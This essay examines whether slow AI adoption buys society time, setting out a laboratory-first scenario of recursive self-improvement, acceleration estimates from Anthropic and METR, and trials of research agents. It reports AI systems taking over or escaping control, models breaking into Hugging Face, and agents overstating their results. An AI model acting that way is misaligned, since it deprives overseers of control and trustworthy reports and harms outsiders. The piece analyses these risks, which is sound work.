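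Restriction and resilience can work together. Restricting capable models can give companies a few extra months, which help only if they use the time to fix their software. Narayanan and Kapoor's greatest fear about relying on restriction is that a single technical advance could make capable models much cheaper to train. Attackers would then get them early, when organisations that had counted on the restriction had made few repairs.

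## AI research automated inside the laboratories

Unlike an attacker, who must first obtain a capable model, the laboratory that trained the model has it from the start and can use it to develop the next one before anyone outside knows it exists. If this sped up AI research enough, capabilities could jump inside one or two companies. People could then lose control of the new systems, which might act against their developers' wishes in ways nobody could stop. A court that still used a 2005 risk score would play no part in this process, so its caution would not give society more time.

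### The laboratory-first pathway

The AI Futures Project's account of such a jump comes down to four steps.

1. A laboratory uses its newest model for its own research. Laboratories face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI, so the obstacles that slow a hospital hardly apply.
2. The model speeds up the research. This produces a better model, which speeds it up further.
3. Capabilities reach extreme levels in a comparatively short time.
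4. The wider world starts to matter. The laboratory can use its superintelligent system to get past the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

The government and the military are the other key adopters in the AI Futures Project's scenario. As evidence that both are moving quickly, the group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. The contracts are evidence of what the department hopes to do, but soldiers may use the products very little. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their 2025 essay, so their case for slow diffusion offers no reassurance about it.

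Both sides expect progress to be continuous, but they disagree about how fast it will be. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually larger role in AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is perfectly continuous but very steep. By late 2026, researchers had begun to measure the pace.

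### Signs of acceleration

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This share is a poor measure of research speed, because a company can write ten times as much code without learning ten times as much from it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives more direct evidence by estimating how much research Claude leads. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated it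 on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task meant roughly that Claude did most of it from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

The estimate relies on Claude's ratings of Claude, and it does not show whether the tasks Claude led were the important ones. Using a threshold can also exaggerate change. If many tasks were just below "led" in February, a modest improvement in the model could have pushed them over the threshold together.

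METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates.

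| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise its staff |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Every estimate is above 1, though the lowest is only barely above it. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, this implies that without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. The 80% figure matters because an acceleration from hiring or better management would not reinforce itself. It is also the hardest number for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted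 the reasons for it.

Doubling overall progress would take much more than doubling what researchers get done, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how good the methods are. In terms of growth, the two add up:

growth in capability = growth from better methods + growth from more computing

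Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total growth doubles from two units to four while computing still contributes one, better methods must now contribute three. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their work and their experiments matter equally, so that methods improve at a rate proportional to

√(researchers' work × computing for experiments)

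With the same computing power, tripling that rate takes nine times the work. Easy ideas also run out first, so that multiple has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After allowing for this and for other causes of the speed-up, Cotra estimates roughly ten times the work, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report informally.

The result depends heavily on the formula. If researchers' work counted for more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate would take only about five times the work. The staff's estimates are also weak support. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because of its sample size and partly because people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately.

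Cotra's most alarming claim is that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. These forecasts extend a trend that is about a year old and rests largely on unpublished evidence. METR's staff looked for obstacles that would stop further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

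### Where the agents fail

AI has done badly in tests of whole research projects. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which models were asked to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

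Epoch AI's comparison covers only one technique, and it is demanding. Researchers publish the ideas that work, so Epoch AI compared a few attempts by each model with a success picked from a great many human attempts. Still, a laboratory that wanted AI to take over its research would need it to produce such successes.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN started from. Each agent had six days, a computer, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they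 would submissions to a leading conference.

The reviewers rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers liked their literature reviews and initial ideas. But the agents lacked judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism, and when it was damning, they added caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the work.

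Kapoor and Narayanan worked on this study, and its result supports their side of the argument. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they graded only two. But a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways. Before the experiments, a dozen collaborators gave the agents a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which proved too pessimistic.

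The harsh AI reviews may matter most for what comes next, because if AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, laboratories could train agents to satisfy them, and the agents' judgement might improve quickly. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as discerning.

Anthropic's progress could have doubled even with agents this poor at research, most likely because people still choose the questions while agents do much of the rest. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which suit AI best. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising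 well-defined scores. If it depends mostly on the latter, agents can already do a large part of what matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay gives a reason to think new ideas matter more. It cites an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. Agents that run more experiments but abandon their boldest ideas within hours could make this worse.

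Both camps expected people to remain a bottleneck. In their joint statement for Asterisk, they predicted that before strong AGI, automating one part of AI research would leave another part holding it back, so progress would speed up, "but not dramatically so". Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at roughly twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. The company wrote in its share filing that it might imminently meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If Cotra is right, the joint prediction was probably too cautious.

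Slow adoption elsewhere explains neither why AI research sped up inside the laboratories nor what limits the speedup. Anthropic's research accelerated while AI assisted with about 6% of American work hours. If poor judgement now keeps AI from improving itself quickly, society has extra time because of a weakness in the models, which one better release could fix.

### Deployment, power and feedback

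Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that none of this is dangerous until someone deploys the result. They hold that risks arise mainly from deployment, so how fast developers improve their methods has little direct effect on risk. They are right about many harms. For example, a chatbot that gives bad tax advice hurts nobody while it stays in the laboratory.

A laboratory that uses a model for research has already deployed it. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August. An automatic monitor stopped about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers receive the 50 or so most urgent. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless mistakes, and the blocking shows that the monitor catches something. Still, this is an enormous deployment, and it requires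 no outside customers. It can also harm outsiders who never chose to use the models, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Even if risk comes from deployment, slow adoption by customers may not delay it, because developers use their own models first.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should worry about AI's power rather than its intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and say people have gained it through tools and knowledge while their brains stayed much the same. Capable AI systems would have to acquire a great deal of power before people lost control, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent that. Developers can limit each system's access to what its task requires, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. They also expect that AI will not meaningfully outdo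 trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests, which would make it easier to control.

The AI Futures Project replies with a joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size also has many dimensions, so it may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a human, but a jumbo jet obviously is. The joke answers the claim that intelligence is too vague to compare, but it doesn't answer the point about power, since even a brilliant system can do little without access to anything.

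It is hard to withhold access from AI in a research laboratory, though, because an agent that improves AI models needs to work on their code, run large experiments and sometimes change the models themselves. Both camps agreed in Asterisk that current AI should not have autonomous control of data centres or technology companies, but a laboratory that hands over more and more of its research to AI is moving in that direction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to discourage this, but they also acknowledge that companies in many industries neglected safety when other people suffered the harm, until regulators stepped in. A laboratory in a close race would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. The number of hospitals that use its products has no bearing on whether its controls are good enough.

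Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining reply does depend on slow adoption. They doubt that anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they see generality as a property of a system and its environment together. An AI would have to learn a manager's job partly by doing it in real companies, and companies would let it in only gradually. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption would also delay the most capable systems.

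The AI Futures Project replies that this argument treats inefficient learning as a fixed limit. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. An AI that learned as efficiently would need far less experience, and ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly teenagers learn, since they have already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. It also assumes that AI research will make learning much more efficient, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

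A stronger answer to the argument from slow adoption is that AI research needs little from the outside world. A laboratory can try a new training method on its own computers and often know within days whether it worked, without waiting for a hospital or other institution to adopt the AI. Some dangers also arise well before strong AGI. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI used models they had not released to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

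Narayanan and Kapoor write, in a passage quoted in the Asterisk statement, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of recursive self-improvement.

### Who pays for frontier training

Slow adoption might still restrain the laboratories by limiting their budgets. Training a frontier model is expensive, and the money comes from customers and investors. If hospitals, banks and law firms bought little AI, developers might not be able to afford the next round of training.

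Revenue supports research by giving companies more money for computing power, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. But revenue growth has been accelerating. Todd finds that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Much of that growth can come from customers who adopt quickly, such as software companies. Courts that keep their old regression models would not have spent enough on AI to fund a training run.

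Spending on AI is also far ahead of sales. OpenAI and Anthropic passed a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July, while Lichtenberg put companies' worldwide investment in AI in 2026 at over $1 trillion. The comparison is rough, because the larger figure includes data centres that serve ordinary customers and spending by many other companies. Even so, most of the money for the build-out comes from investors and profitable technology companies that expect wide adoption later, rather than from current users.

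A hypothetical laboratory illustrates the link between sales and research. It earns $40 billion a year, spends half of that on computing for research, and raises another $30 billion from investors for the same purpose, which gives it a research computing budget of $50 billion. If sales fell by a quarter, that budget would fall by $5 billion, or 10%. If the weak sales also led investors to halve their contribution, it would fall by $20 billion in total, or 40%. By Cotra's formula, 40% less computing for experiments would slow the improvement of methods by about 23%.

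A loss of confidence among investors could therefore slow AI research noticeably, but it would probably not stop it, since the data centres already built would still be there. A laboratory with idle computers could even move them from serving customers to doing research, and weak demand would then speed up research. Slow adoption could restrain the laboratories in the future, but with spending at its 2026 level, it is hardly doing so now.

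### Secrecy and internal use

Both camps would want to know if AI self-improvement was happening. In Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the three researchers from *AI 2027* agreed that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if they occurred in secret. They want developers to tell the public promptly about capability trends, safety incidents and the methods they use to control their models. They also want independent auditors to evaluate systems during training as well as at the end.

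The public could easily have missed the acceleration at Anthropic because it became clear only with unreleased models included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump at Mythos.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought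 they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk freely. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Evidence that lets outsiders check a claim about faster research might also show rivals how to speed up their own. One way round this problem is to let trusted outsiders see everything and report what they can. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

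Such access is voluntary, and the law requires much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is unusual in covering internal use at all. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of those risks, which the state can keep confidential. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. Under its preamble, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely internally, unless the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Neither law, as passed, requires a company to tell the public how much AI is speeding up its research.
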